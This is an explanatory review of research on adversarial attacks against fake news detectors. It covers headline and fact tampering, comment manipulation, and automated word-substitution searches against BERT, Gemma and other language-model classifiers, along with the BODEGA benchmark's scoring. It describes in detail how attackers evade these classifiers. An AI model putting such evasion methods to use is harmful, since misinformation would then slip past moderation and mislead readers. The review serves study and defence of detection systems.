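# Adversarial manipulation of headlines and article content to fool fake news detectors, and why it is hard to spot

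## What fake news detectors read and who can change it

A fake news detector is a program that labels a news article real or fake. Computer scientists build detectors mainly for online platforms, where users post far more articles than fact-checkers can read. Detectors rely on text that other people write, and some of those people want the label to be wrong. They may reword a headline, alter a fact in the body, republish the article under a more respectable name or plant comments below it, so that false news passes as real or true news looks fake. Researchers call such changes adversarial attacks, and many of them leave the article looking ordinary.

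### From an article to a verdict

The article fields a detector can read are the headline, the body, the source (the outlet's name or web address) and the readers' comments. Few detectors use all four. Most detectors in the research literature are trained classifiers, which are statistical models that learn from thousands of labelled articles. *MALCOM* (Le, Wang and Lee, 2020) describes a typical design. One neural network turns the article's text into a list of 512 numbers, another turns the comments into a second list, and a final layer combines the two lists into a probability that the article is fake. The detector labels the article "fake" if that probability is above a threshold, usually one half.

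Training sets the model's internal parameters. Write x for an article, C for its comments, y for its label (1 for fake, 0 for real) and f(x, C) for the probability that the detector outputs. Training looks for parameters that make the average of this penalty small:

−[ y log f(x, C) + (1 − y) log(1 − f(x, C)) ]

A fake article that the detector gives a 0.9 probability of being fake adds about 0.1 to the penalty, and one that it gives a 0.1 probability adds about 2.3. The formula doesn't include any facts from outside the articles, so any pattern that separates the fake articles from the real ones lowers the penalty, whether or not it has anything to do with truth.

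### What different detectors go by

Some detectors judge articles by their style. One is Fakebox, which Zhou, Guan and colleagues (2019) examined in *Fake News Detection via NLP is Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks*. It checks whether the headline is clickbait and whether the body resembles professional news writing, and adds a score for the web domain. It calls an article "impartial" above 60 points out of 100, "biased" below 40 and "unsure" in between. When Zhou and colleagues ran it on 3,171 real, unaltered articles, it labelled 1,159 impartial and 1,477 biased. Many of the misclassified articles were true stories by people who do not write like journalists, and the misclassified articles often contained words such as "terror", "prison" and "Trump".

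Other detectors use what readers say in reply to an article, who shares it, and how it spreads. One of the five detectors that Le and colleagues attacked, a cut-down version of a system called CSI, takes only the comments as input, not the article's text.

A large language model needs no special training to detect fake news, since a user can ask it for a label. *SARC* (2025), which proposes a new detector, treats this approach as a separate branch of the field. But the model's instructions can still include style and source as criteria. One set of criteria in *Are LLMs Enough for Hyperpartisan, Fake, Polarized and Harmful Content Detection?* (2025) counts neutral, professional language and an established outlet towards "real", and sensational language and unverifiable sources towards "fake".

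Other systems look up evidence before they answer, for instance through a web search. In principle these come closest to checking whether a claim is true, but the measured gains are inconsistent. *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation* (Thibault, Curtis and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4, which newer models have long overtaken, with and without search. On one dataset of Indian news, search raised its F1 score (a measure explained below) from 42.0 to 56.5 percent. On LIAR, a widely used set of politicians' statements, the score fell from 50.7 to 44.8 percent. Thibault and colleagues doubt that fixed labels still measure such systems properly, so the fall may be due as much to the dataset as to search. Breaking news also often has no independent evidence for a search to find.

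### Where the labels come from

Labelling training articles accurately as real or fake is expensive. *Yesterday's News* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2024) distinguishes labels for single claims, whole articles and publishers. Experts can check claims carefully, but only a few at a time. Rating a publisher once and applying that rating to all its articles yields millions of labels, but some are wrong because unreliable outlets also publish true stories. Many datasets mix these methods, for example by taking fake articles from a fact-checking site and articles labelled real from a handful of mainstream outlets.

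When a dataset's fake and real items come from different sources, a classifier can tell them apart just by recognising the source. Wu and Hooi (2022), in *Probing Spurious Correlations in Popular Event-Based Rumor Detection Benchmarks*, found the same fault in rumour datasets whose makers had merged several sources. Single words can also reveal the label. Thibault and colleagues trained a simple model on only the 40 most frequent words of each dataset, and in 12 datasets it predicted the labels far better than it should have. In one of them, nearly every tweet that mentioned a politician was labelled "false".

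The same team asked eight experts whether claims from 29 datasets contained enough information to be judged. The experts said they would have to look something up to judge at least half of the claims. A text-only detector therefore cannot score well on such data by checking facts.

Verhoeven and colleagues tried to take the shortcut away. They collected 4.2 million articles from 488 publishers, masked the outlets' references to themselves, and trained a classifier on ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a volunteer-run database. They scored it with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfection. On publishers it had seen in training the classifier managed 0.48, and on new ones 0.37. When they trained it on left-leaning and centrist outlets and tested it on right-leaning ones, the score dropped from 0.56 to 0.19. Articles about COVID-19, an event absent from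 the training data, caused no drop at all. That is roughly the profile to expect from a model that has learned how certain kinds of outlet write. (A language model that they prompted for comparison did worse, at 0.25, but it was a small one from 2024 and tells little about current models.)

Much false news is sloppier or more lurid than true news, so a detector that relies on style can be useful as long as nobody is trying to beat it.

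### Who controls each field

Normally, only an article's publisher can change its headline or body after publication. Le and colleagues start from this restriction, which means that an attacker who did not publish the article has to manipulate something else. However, anyone can repost a copy of an article and edit that copy.

| Field | Publisher | Someone who reposts a copy | Commenter |
|---|---|---|---|
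| Headline | can change it | can change it on the copy | cannot change it |
| Body | can change it | can change it on the copy | cannot change it |
| Source | chooses its own name and web address | can put another name on the copy | cannot change it |
| Comments | can add some | starts afresh, with none | can add some |

*CogniDir* (Tong, Gong and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction between text that a publisher controls and comments that anyone can add. It formally defines a comment attack as one that only adds comments and leaves the article unchanged. The attack succeeds if the detector then mislabels an article it had labeled correctly.

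### One headline, four manipulations

Take an invented headline that is true: "Council delays bridge repairs until spring".

In fact tampering, the attacker changes what the article claims but keeps its style. The headline becomes "Council cancels bridge repairs". It is now false but as sober as before, so a detector that relies on style still outputs "real".

Disguise changes the wording or presentation but not the claims. Suppose the false story was first headlined "SHOCK: council SCRAPS bridge repairs!!!" and the detector caught it. The attacker tones it down to "Council cancels bridge repairs", and the label changes to "real". The two routes have now produced the same sentence, so someone who sees only the finished article cannot tell which one the attacker took, and it makes no difference to a style-based detector. A system that looks up evidence could in principle catch both, since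 the council's minutes would contradict either version.

Both of these are promotion, which means getting fake news labelled real. Demotion means getting real news labelled fake. Rewriting the true story as "UNBELIEVABLE: council STALLS your bridge repairs until spring!!!" keeps its claim true, but a style-based detector may now flag it. Demotion can therefore work through disguise but not through fact tampering, because once the claim is false, the label "fake" is correct.

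A publisher of false news can edit every field it needs to make a story pass as real. Someone who wants to get a true story labeled fake usually does not own it, and a fake label on an altered copy does not necessarily carry over to the original, so this attacker is left with manipulating the comments.

### Access and measurement

In a white-box attack, the attacker can use the detector's internal parameters to calculate which change would move the output most. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to those parameters. Some black-box attackers can submit articles to the detector and see the labels it returns. In the attack Le and colleagues studied, the attacker cannot do this, so they build a stand-in detector, attack it, and hope the same changes will fool the real one. Le and colleagues assumed that both detectors were trained on the same articles, which favors the attacker.

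Accuracy is the share of all articles that a detector labels correctly. It misleads when fake news is rare. If 5 articles in 100 are fake, a program that calls everything real is 95 percent accurate. F1 avoids this problem by combining recall, the share of fake articles that the detector catches, with precision, the share of its "fake" labels that are right. The formula is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). Verhoeven and colleagues note that F1 still depends on how common fake articles are in the test, so scores from different datasets are hard to compare.

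ROC AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is calculated from the probabilities behind the detector's labels. It is the chance that a randomly chosen fake article gets a higher "fake" probability than a randomly chosen real one, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect ranking. An attack can do great damage without changing ROC AUC. If every real article has a "fake" probability of 0.1 and an attack lowers every fake article's from 0.55 to 0.45, the ranking is still perfect, but a detector with a threshold of 0.5 now detects none of the fake articles.

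The attack success rate is the share of attacked articles that get the label the attacker wants. Researchers usually count only articles that the detector labelled correctly before the attack. If a detector catches 80 of 100 fake articles and an attack flips 40 of those 80, the success rate is 50 percent, and the share of fake articles caught falls from 80 to 40 percent. If the test also includes 100 real articles, of which the detector wrongly flags 10 both before and after the attack, accuracy falls from 85 to 65 percent and F1 from about 84 to 53. A paper may report any of these four measures for the same attack. The success rate can also be high when the attack changes few results. If a detector catches only 10 of 100 fake articles, an attack that flips 9 of them has a 90 percent success rate. Success is counted differently for fact tampering, because the attacker wants the label to stay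 the same.

### Where platforms use detectors today

On the large platforms that describe their methods, an automated label is seldom the final judgment on whether a news story is true. Outside the United States, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, relies on independent fact-checkers, and in many countries its software picks out posts that are likely to be misinformation, according to its page *How fact-checking works*. An older copy of the page, *How fact checking works*, lists how people are responding among the signals the software uses. An article that fools this software avoids one route to a fact-checker, but it has not been certified as true.

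In the United States, Meta announced in January 2025 that it was replacing fact-checkers with Community Notes, short corrections that users write and other users rate. About 240 notes now appear each day, around a quarter of them about US politics (Mantzarlis, 2026, *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians*). Coverage looks thin, with notes on just 3 percent of the false Instagram posts that one fact-checking site had debunked (Mantzarlis, 2026, *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*). Meta is nevertheless testing the system in 16 Latin American countries as a step towards ending fact-checking there, over the objections of its oversight board (The Straits Times, 2026, *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes*).

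X, where Community Notes began, has gone further in automating the writing. Its engineers Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that the company's AI writer produced 52 percent of the notes shown to users in June 2026. DiResta (2026) found in *Briefing* that the figure was 55 percent by September. A note still appears only if human raters who normally disagree with one another approve it. Users also influence which posts the AI writers receive, by requesting a note or by asking X's chatbot under a post whether it is true. So on both companies' platforms, outsiders supply some of the signals used to decide what gets checked.

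Language models have spread fastest in general moderation, which means enforcing rules on matters such as spam and abuse. By June 2026 they had replaced human reviewers for about half of Meta's review requests, according to a Financial Times report that Wallace (2026) cites in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway*. Those reviews don't involve judging whether a news story is true. Wallace also cites the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, which found in October 2026 that platforms have disclosed little about how their automated and crowdsourced systems work or are tested. Outside researchers therefore mostly attack detectors they can run themselves, and it is largely a guess how far their results apply to the platforms' own systems.

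## Hand-made edits to headlines and facts

The simplest way to fool a detector that relies on style is to take a true article it accepts and change the facts. Zhou and colleagues used hand-made edits of this kind against the commercial detector Fakebox in 2019. Fakebox is now defunct, but later researchers tried the same edits on other detectors.

### Three edits to articles that Fakebox trusted

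Zhou and colleagues used a public collection of 6,335 articles, about half of them real and half fake. They picked real articles that Fakebox classified as "impartial" and altered them in three ways.

Fact distortion changes a person, place, number or action. For example, "12 people were injured in the shooting" becomes "24 people were killed in the shooting". In one test, replacing every "Walmart" with "Apple" in the body of an article headlined "Is the GOP losing Walmart?" lowered the article's score by 0.0073 on a scale from 0 to 1.

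Subject-object exchange reverses who did what to whom. For example, a story in which police shot a gangster becomes one in which a gangster shot a policeman. The exchange did not change the detector's score at all. Zhou and colleagues explain that it leaves the word counts unchanged, so a program that relies on them cannot detect the edit.

In cause confounding, the attacker invents a causal link between unrelated events or cuts inconvenient parts of a story. In an example about the Boy Scouts, one true statement dates a condom policy to 1992, another reports a decision to accept gay and lesbian members, and the altered version claims that the decision led to the policy. To test this kind of attack, Zhou and colleagues merged an article about Walmart, which scored 0.7151, with one about local politics in Cleveland, which scored 0.7652. The merged article scored 0.8585, higher than either.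 When they merged an "impartial" article with a "biased" one, the score fell between the two.

### How much this proves

These are all attempts at fact tampering, so an attack succeeds if the label doesn't change. Zhou and colleagues give scores only for single cases. They mention that tampering with other articles didn't lower the score by much either, but they don't say how many articles they tried or how many kept their label, so there is no attack success rate.

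One example is nearly enough for the subject-object exchange, because the explanation is mechanical, but it isn't enough for fact distortion. Swapping in a word that Fakebox penalizes, such as "terror", could lower the article's score far more than "Apple" did. The merged article is the weakest evidence of the three, because a text pasted together from two true articles contains no false sentence, and Zhou and colleagues don't say that they added one. The result suggests that Fakebox doesn't check whether an article is coherent, but it doesn't show that Fakebox would fail to detect an invented cause.

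The edits also left the headlines unchanged, so one still named Walmart while the story below it was about Apple. A program that compares headlines with body text could use that mismatch to detect the edit, since *Fake News Early Detection* (2019) reports that in two datasets the headlines of fake stories resembled the body text less than those of true stories did. A careful attacker would change the headline too, and nobody knows how Fakebox would have classified the result.

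Fakebox often misclassified articles that nobody had altered. Of the real articles on which it gave a definite verdict, it labelled 56.03 percent biased. Because these articles were unaltered, that figure does not measure how well a demotion attack would work. Of the 1,696 articles it labelled impartial, 537, almost a third, were unaltered fakes. Zhou and colleagues measured its accuracy at 62.4 percent, even after leaving out the articles on which it was unsure, while an earlier report had put it above 95 percent.

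Language models make fewer errors of this kind, but some still make many. In *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, Lai (2026) had four models label real articles from a mostly entertainment-focused dataset, using only the text. GPT-5.2 labeled 20.9 percent of the real entertainment stories and 12.1 percent of the real hard news as fake. DeepSeek-V3.2 did so for 17.5 and 7.4 percent, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash made very few such errors. These results aren't directly comparable with the Fakebox test, which used different articles, and newer models have since come out.

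In the same study, Lai resubmitted the 249 entertainment stories that DeepSeek had wrongly called fake, unedited and with the same prompt and the randomness setting at zero. DeepSeek changed its label for 94 of them. A changed label after an edit is therefore weak evidence that the edit caused the change, unless the researcher has also rerun the original.

### Scripted edits to political news

Flores and Hao (2022), in *An Adversarial Benchmark for Fake News Detection Models*, used scripts and counted the results instead of relying on single cases. They built their detectors on BERT, a language model that researchers often adapt for labelling text. They trained one on LIAR, the set of politicians' statements, and one on a Kaggle dataset of articles from the 2016 US presidential election.

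The first script negates sentences by turning "is" into "is not" and vice versa. The second swaps a named politician for a random one from the other party, so that "John Kerry rejects suggestions of U.S. involvement in Turkey coup" becomes a statement about Sarah Sanders. For these swaps, Flores and Hao checked by hand that the original was real and that the change would make it false. The third mildly disguises fake statements by removing adverbs such as "totally" and "absolutely".

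| Edit | What the label should do | Labels changed, LIAR | Labels changed, Kaggle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negate sentences | change | 15.5% | 0.3% |
| Swap the politician's party | change from real to fake | 20.0% | 4.0% |
| Remove intensifying adverbs | stay fake | 0.0% | 0.9% |

A perfect detector would score 100, 100 and 0 percent. Both classifiers fail the first two tests badly and pass the third, but the pass may not mean much because, as Flores and Hao concede, the classifiers may be unresponsive to small edits of any kind. A detector that never changes its label would also score 0 percent on the third test.

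The Kaggle classifier labelled 98.8 percent of the unaltered test articles correctly but hardly ever changed its label when a script reversed what the sentences said, so it can't have achieved that score by working out what the articles claim. The LIAR results are less informative. That classifier seems more responsive, but it was right on only 57.5 percent of unaltered statements, not much better than chance, and some of its changed labels may be noise. Flores and Hao also caution that the script doesn't always negate a sentence completely.

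Names that appeared only once or twice in the data had some of the strongest effects on the Kaggle classifier, pushing it towards or away from "fake", while "Trump", "Hillary" and "Obama" averaged close to zero. The effect of a name swap therefore probably depends on which names the attacker picks, which is another reason not to generalise from Walmart and Apple.

### Training a detector to spot the edits

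An obvious defence is to train the detector on examples of tampering. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) tested this defence in *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, using negations in New York Times articles. Their script deleted some occurrences of "not" and "no" and inserted the same number elsewhere, where a language model rated them plausible, so the total count could not reveal the edits. They then trained a strong style-based detector to tell the edited articles from the originals. It reached 53 percent accuracy with two changes per article, which they describe as complete failure. With six changes it reached 65 percent, and with ten it did no better.

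Swapped names are easier to catch. Jawahar, Abdul-Mageed and Lakshmanan (2022), in *Automatic Detection of Entity-Manipulated Text using Factual Knowledge*, replaced people, organisations and places in thousands of news articles and trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, to detect the altered ones. It was 66 to 67 percent accurate when one name had changed throughout the article, and 79 to 84 percent when up to three had. Three random names tend not to fit the surrounding text. An attacker needs only one swap, the hardest kind to detect, to blame the wrong company for a scandal.

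Both experiments favour the defender, because the detector is trained on edits made with the attacker's method. A detector that has never seen such edits would do worse, as happened in the negation experiment.

Zhou and colleagues had proposed a different remedy, a database of facts about news events that the public would keep up to date. They called the proposal a straw man and noted its main weakness, that attackers could edit the database too. Jawahar and colleagues tested a related idea by giving their detector access to YAGO, an existing database of facts drawn largely from Wikipedia. Accuracy never rose by more than two percentage points, and the detector missed more than 85 percent of the swapped names. Many of the names weren't in YAGO, and facts that had only just become true wouldn't be either.

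Searching the web helps detectors more. In *Detecting Manipulated Contents Using Knowledge-Grounded Inference*, Meng, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 2,500 real headlines, with summaries where available, and produced 4,270 false versions by negating them or changing names, places and numbers. On average, a false version differed from the original in only about 8 of 127 characters. Without search, the small language model Llama 3.1 8B labeled 56.6 percent of the real headlines and 58.8 percent of the negated ones as manipulated, so it could barely tell them apart. With three web pages to consult, it correctly identified 93.9 percent of the negated versions and 91.0 percent of those with changed details.

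The high detection rates came with false alarms. Even with search, the system rejected about a third of the true headlines. In one case it stated that Rishi Sunak was still Britain's prime minister, although the search results named Keir Starmer. A current model would probably make fewer such mistakes. The setup may partly explain the high detection rates, because each false headline came from a published story and a search would often turn up the original. This is realistic for an attacker who tampers with someone else's article, but if a publisher invents a story, there is no original to find.

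### When the label ought to change

Many robustness tests assume that a small edit shouldn't change a detector's verdict, which is fair for typos but not for negation. Negating a true headline usually makes it false, so a detector that still labels it "real" is usually wrong.

Raza, Paulen-Patterson and Ding (2024), in *Fake News Detection*, altered one headline, "CDC confirms new treatment effective against flu", in 14 ways and gave all 15 versions to five detectors. Two of the edits reversed the claim, so that the CDC, the US public health agency, either confirms that the treatment is *not* effective or "denies" that it is. The paper still treats "real" as the correct label for both. The two language models, Llama 2 and Mistral, output "real" for every version, which the paper counts as superior robustness. BERT output "fake" for six versions, including the two reversed ones.

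Under the paper's scoring, the language models get 15 out of 15 and BERT gets 9. (The totals printed in the paper differ slightly from its own rows.) If the two reversed headlines count as fake, the language models lead 13 to 11. If the version that begins "CDC rumor" and says the treatment "might be" effective also counts as fake, they tie at 12. One headline is too little evidence to settle the question. The detectors had also trained on articles of more than 150 words, so a lone headline of about eight words was unlike anything in their training data.

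Some edits leave a headline true. Meng and colleagues point out that if at least 150 people have died in protests in Bangladesh, a headline that says "at least 100" is still true. Similarly, "Ukraine wins its first medal" at the Paris Olympics would also be true of many other countries. Meng and colleagues therefore had people check the altered headlines. A script can't guarantee that its edits change the meaning. When Schuster and colleagues examined the edited articles that human judges had accepted as real, they found that the inserted negation had changed the meaning in only 60 percent of them. Counting the rest as successful deceptions overstates how well the attack works.

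### What is known about headlines alone

Headlines differ greatly between reliable and unreliable outlets. In *This Just In*, Horne and Adalı (2017) compared real and fake political news from around the 2016 US election. The fake headlines were longer, with more names, more words in capitals, and fewer small words such as "the" and "on". They often included the story's main claims. One begins "BREAKING BOMBSHELL: NYPD Blows Whistle on New Hillary Emails" and goes on to list five alleged crimes. A real headline from the same collection, "Preexisting Conditions and Republican Plans to Replace Obamacare", names a topic without making a claim. Horne and Adalı suggest that fake headlines are meant for people who won't read any further.

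On a dataset of 150 articles, four simple features of the headline, such as average word length, separated real from fake news with 78 percent accuracy, against 71 percent for four features of the body. On the study's other dataset, of 71 articles, the body features did better, with 77 percent against 71 percent for headlines. The researchers chose the features using the same articles they tested on, which inflates all four figures. It is safe to say that headlines carry a real signal, but this study doesn't show whether it is stronger than the signal in the body.

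*Robust Fake News Detection Over Time and Attack* (Horne, Nørregaard and Adali, 2019), which also simulates publishers manipulating their own articles, repeats the description of unreliable headlines as long and full of claims. It cites the earlier paper for this, so it isn't independent confirmation. Its new evidence comes from a much larger set of 158,500 articles by 48 outlets. Over ten months, the complexity and biased wording of headlines lost little of their value for classification. The writing style of the body was a better guide to unreliable news at first, but lost more of its value over the same period.

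A detector that uses only headlines misses most unreliable news. In *"Attention" for Detecting Unreliable News in the Information Age* (2017), one headline-only classifier was right in 73 percent of the cases it flagged but caught just 25 percent of the unreliable articles. A similar classifier for body text was about as precise and caught 51 percent. Three quarters of unreliable articles would therefore get past such a headline-only detector without any edits. The rest could presumably get past it with shorter, vaguer headlines, but those would no longer convey the claim to people who read only headlines.

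A new headline on an old article wouldn't look suspicious in itself. According to *An Exploration of Verbatim Content Republishing by News Producers* (2018), 58.57 percent of the articles that outlets copied from one another had a noticeably different headline. CBS News and PBS were among the outlets that changed headlines most often, while Breitbart and The Gateway Pundit were among those that changed them most drastically.

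*Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026; a different Zhou from the Fakebox study) reports the most recent experiment to change only the headline. Zhou and Zhang wrote five headlines for each of 60 events, half real and half invented, and asked four Chinese language models to rate on five-point scales how misleading each headline was and how severe the event was. A negative verb raised the misleadingness rating by 0.33 to 1.06 points compared with a neutral headline, depending on the model. Emotional wording combined with an approximate number raised the severity rating by 0.65 to 0.88 points, and a positive spin lowered it by 0.34 to 0.52. When the models also received the article's body, the shift in severity shrank by 54 to 80 percent.

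The ratings from all four models shifted in the same direction, which is decent evidence that headline wording affects how language models judge news. This doesn't show that detectors were fooled, because a loaded headline may well deserve a higher misleadingness rating. Twenty human raters also found the negative-verb headlines more misleading, by 0.76 points. Zhou and Zhang didn't ask for a verdict of real or fake, so it's unclear how often a shift of under one point would change a label.

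The evidence on headlines alone is therefore very thin. For real-or-fake verdicts on a headline without its summary or article, the only evidence is one flu headline from Raza and colleagues. The short texts that Meng and colleagues tampered with often included a summary. Flores and Hao print some examples that look like headlines, but they report no separate results for headlines. None of these studies keeps an article's body fixed, changes only the headline and counts how many real-or-fake labels change. If Zhou and Zhang's severity ratings apply here, changing the headline would have a considerably smaller effect on a detector that also reads the body.

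## Automated searches for words that flip the verdict

A publisher whose false story is already labeled "fake" needs to disguise the story rather than tamper with facts. Guessing which words a trained detector depends on is hard, but a program can find them by changing words one at a time and checking how the detector's output changes.

### How the search works

Most of these programs work in roughly the same way. The program submits the article and records the probability that the detector assigns to "fake". It then resubmits the article many times, leaving out a different word each time, and ranks the words by how far the probability falls without them. Starting with the top-ranked word, it tries replacements, which may be misspellings, synonyms from a thesaurus or words that a language model rates as likely in that position. It keeps the replacement that lowers the probability most and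 moves on to the next word. It stops when the label flips, when it runs out of words, or when it reaches its limit on submissions to the detector.

*Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion, 2023) describes an attack on a detector that looks for propaganda in single sentences. The detector labelled a sentence beginning "Despite the hysteria of the left" as propaganda with 94.76 percent confidence. The attacking program tried 26 versions, and the one that began with "Given" instead of "Despite" was labelled "no propaganda" with 54.65 percent confidence. Because the search stops at the first version that changes the label, the altered text will tend to end up just past the threshold, and retraining the detector might be enough to catch it again.

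The number of queries is the main obstacle to attacking a real platform. Batool, Canino and colleagues, in *A Black-box Adversarial Attack on Fake News Detection Systems*, point out that posting many versions of a story looks like spam and would almost certainly get the account blocked. The attacks they tried averaged between 14 and 133 queries per statement, even on the short political statements in LIAR. The search also needs the detector's probability, which platforms don't publish.

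Batool and colleagues avoid both problems by running the whole search on a stand-in detector and submitting only the finished text to the real target, once. The attacks lose much of their effect when transferred to the target. They lowered its accuracy by 3 to 10 percentage points, depending on the attack and the stand-in. Its accuracy was only 57 percent to begin with, so the experiment is weak evidence of how well the method works on a good detector.

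### The first tests on fake news detectors

In *How Vulnerable Are Automatic Fake News Detection Methods to Adversarial Attacks?* (2021), Koenders, Schneider and colleagues ran nine ready-made attacks from a public software library against three detectors, built on the language models RoBERTa, BERTweet and Flair. They attacked only about 40 false texts, each a single sentence rather than a full article. Averaged over the nine attacks, the success rate was 72 percent against BERTweet, 68 percent against RoBERTa and 55 percent against Flair.

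An attacker would pick the best attack, though, not the average one. TextFooler, which swaps words for others with similar meanings, flipped the verdict on every statement that BERTweet had caught. The equivalent figure works out at 95 percent for RoBERTa and 92 percent for Flair. Koenders and colleagues call Flair much less vulnerable, partly because TextFooler succeeded on only 66 percent of its statements, but that is a share of all statements, including the 28 percent that Flair had got wrong before the attack. Flair's real advantage was against misspellings. The least successful attack mainly changes names, numbers and places. It succeeded on 2 to 20 percent of all statements, which fits the earlier evidence that detectors hardly react to altered facts.

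Koenders and colleagues expect people to see through many of their altered statements, one of which reads "TrOmp hsut down American airportA on 4 Jul 201B". Flores and Hao are therefore generous in crediting this study and two others with "cleverly written fake news articles that evade detection".

*All Your Fake Detector are Belong to Us* (Ali, Khan and colleagues, 2021) tested four of these attacks on four older types of neural network, trained on three datasets. Recurrent networks, which process a text word by word, resisted the attacks best, though Batool and colleagues, summarising the same study, rank convolutional networks slightly higher. Detectors were generally more robust when they read a longer stretch of text.

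In *SALSA*, Raj, Mukherjee and colleagues attacked DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, by changing words in whole articles, trying to flip verdicts from fake to real and from real to fake. Their program uses an existing method to estimate how much each word contributed to the verdict, rather than testing replacements one by one. It then replaces 20 words per article with the most similar words from a pool of 100 that push the verdict the other way.

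| Dataset | Accuracy before the attack | Real articles flipped to "fake" | Fake articles flipped to "real" |
|---|---|---|---|
| NELA-GT-2018 | 91.7% | 57.9% | 31.2% |
| TFG | 99.0% | 68.2% | 8.4% |

Demotion (getting a real article classified as fake) was far easier than promotion (the reverse). Raj and colleagues suggest that real articles contain recognisable signs of quality, such as a mention of Reuters, and that disturbing these is easier than making a fake article look genuine. This is little help to attackers, who can seldom edit the stories they want to discredit.

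The high figures should also be discounted because none of the study's measures of success account for whether the meaning survived, and in the study's own example it didn't. "The UK Parliament unexpectedly rejects a major tax proposal" became a headline about the UK *Consulate* rejecting a tax *treaty*. If the first headline is true, the second is presumably false, so a detector that now labels it "fake" is right.

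The comparison attacks also gave odd results. When Raj and colleagues tried Flores and Hao's edits, negating sentences flipped the verdicts on 31.1 percent of the real NELA articles, and deleting adverbs flipped 31.3 percent. It would be quite a coincidence for such different edits to have the same effect. Both also corrected about a third of the detector's existing errors on real articles. Running an article through the script seems to have been enough to change many verdicts, whatever the edit. If so, the careful choice of words accounts for only part of SALSA's success.

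### BODEGA and its score

Each of these studies used its own data, detectors and definition of success, so their results are hard to compare. Przybyła and colleagues built a common test bench, BODEGA, to deal with this. It has four tasks, with about 400 texts to attack in each:

- **Hyperpartisan news:** whole articles, labelled by the overall bias of the outlet.
- **Propaganda:** single sentences from newspaper articles, which experts have marked for propaganda techniques.
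- **Fact-checking:** one-sentence claims together with passages from Wikipedia that support or refute them.
- **Rumours:** Twitter threads about events such as the Charlie Hebdo attack, including the replies.

The news task comes closest to fake news detection, but its labels don't record whether an article is true. An attack on it succeeds if a partisan article passes as the work of a neutral outlet.

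Przybyła and colleagues ran eight existing attacks against four detectors, which they call victims: a small neural network trained from scratch (BiLSTM), BERT, and the 2-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Gemma, Google's open language model. They trained each victim separately for every task. The attacker can see the victim's probabilities, knows its general design and training data, and can send unlimited queries. Przybyła and colleagues call this a grey-box setting and admit that it gives attackers more access than platforms now allow.

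Counting flipped labels isn't enough, because an attack could flip any label by replacing the text with a different one. The BODEGA score therefore multiplies three numbers between 0 and 1:

score = flip × meaning × spelling

*Flip* is 1 if the label changed and 0 otherwise. *Meaning* comes from BLEURT, a model that rates how similar two sentences are in meaning. For longer texts, BODEGA pairs up the most similar sentences from the two versions and averages their ratings. It calculates *Spelling* by dividing the number of single-character edits needed to turn one text into the other by the length of the longer text, then subtracting the result from 1.

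The paper's invented headline "Radioactive dust approaching after fire in a Ukrainian power plant!" is 67 characters long. Changing "approaching" to "coming" takes at least 7 single-character edits, so the spelling score is 1 − 7/67, or about 0.90. If BLEURT gives the pair 0.80 for meaning and the label flips, the overall score is 1 × 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72. If the label doesn't flip, the overall score is 0.

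An attack's overall score is the average over all texts. BERT-ATTACK, which uses a language model to suggest replacement words, flipped BERT's label for 96 percent of the news articles, with average scores of 0.64 for meaning and 0.97 for spelling. Multiplying the three figures gives about 0.60.

Attacks with similar overall scores can differ in how many labels they flip and how well they preserve the text. Averaged over the four victim models, two attacks on news articles scored almost the same, 0.36 and 0.34, but one flipped 60 percent of the labels with a meaning score of 0.61, and the other flipped 77 percent with a meaning score of 0.46. The spelling factor also lowers the score of any thorough rewording, even one that keeps every claim. One older paraphrasing program flipped 82 percent of the news articles and still scored 0.00. That program also lost the articles' meaning, but the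 score would be a poor guide to a modern language model that rewrites whole articles competently.

### Whether larger models are harder to fool

The table shows the highest score that any of the eight attacks achieved in promotion, which covers non-credible texts that the detector had correctly caught. A higher score means the detector is more vulnerable.

| Task | BiLSTM | BERT | Gemma 2B | Gemma 7B |
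|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperpartisan news | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Propaganda | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Fact-checking | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Rumours | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.44 |

Przybyła and colleagues emphasise that the Gemma models were mostly easier to fool than the smaller and older BERT, by up to 27 percent in the fact-checking task, and conclude that a smaller model may be the better choice where attacks are likely. But in their tests on news articles, Gemma 7B was harder to fool than BERT. BERT-ATTACK flipped 95 percent of the partisan articles that BERT had caught, with about 750 queries per article. Against Gemma 7B, it flipped 55 percent and needed about 2,300. Greater accuracy doesn't explain the difference, because the two models detected partisan articles about equally well, with F1 scores of 0.76 for Gemma 7B and 0.75 for BERT.

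Neither study supports a general rule about model size, though Raj and colleagues report that larger models are more susceptible. Raj's team chose the words to swap with DistilBERT and then tried the altered articles on RoBERTa, which is bigger. Demotion flipped 78 percent of real articles on RoBERTa and 58 percent on DistilBERT, but promotion worked much worse on RoBERTa, at 13 percent against 31 for DistilBERT. Even the largest of these models is tiny by 2026 standards.

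### Why long articles behave differently from short claims

Each word in a long article contributes little to the verdict, so the attacker has to change more words and needs more queries to find them. BERT-ATTACK used about 76 queries per propaganda sentence and 910 per news article, averaged over the four victim models. But a long article also offers many more words to try, and a few dozen changed characters hardly show among several thousand. The news task was therefore one of the easiest to attack when queries were unlimited.

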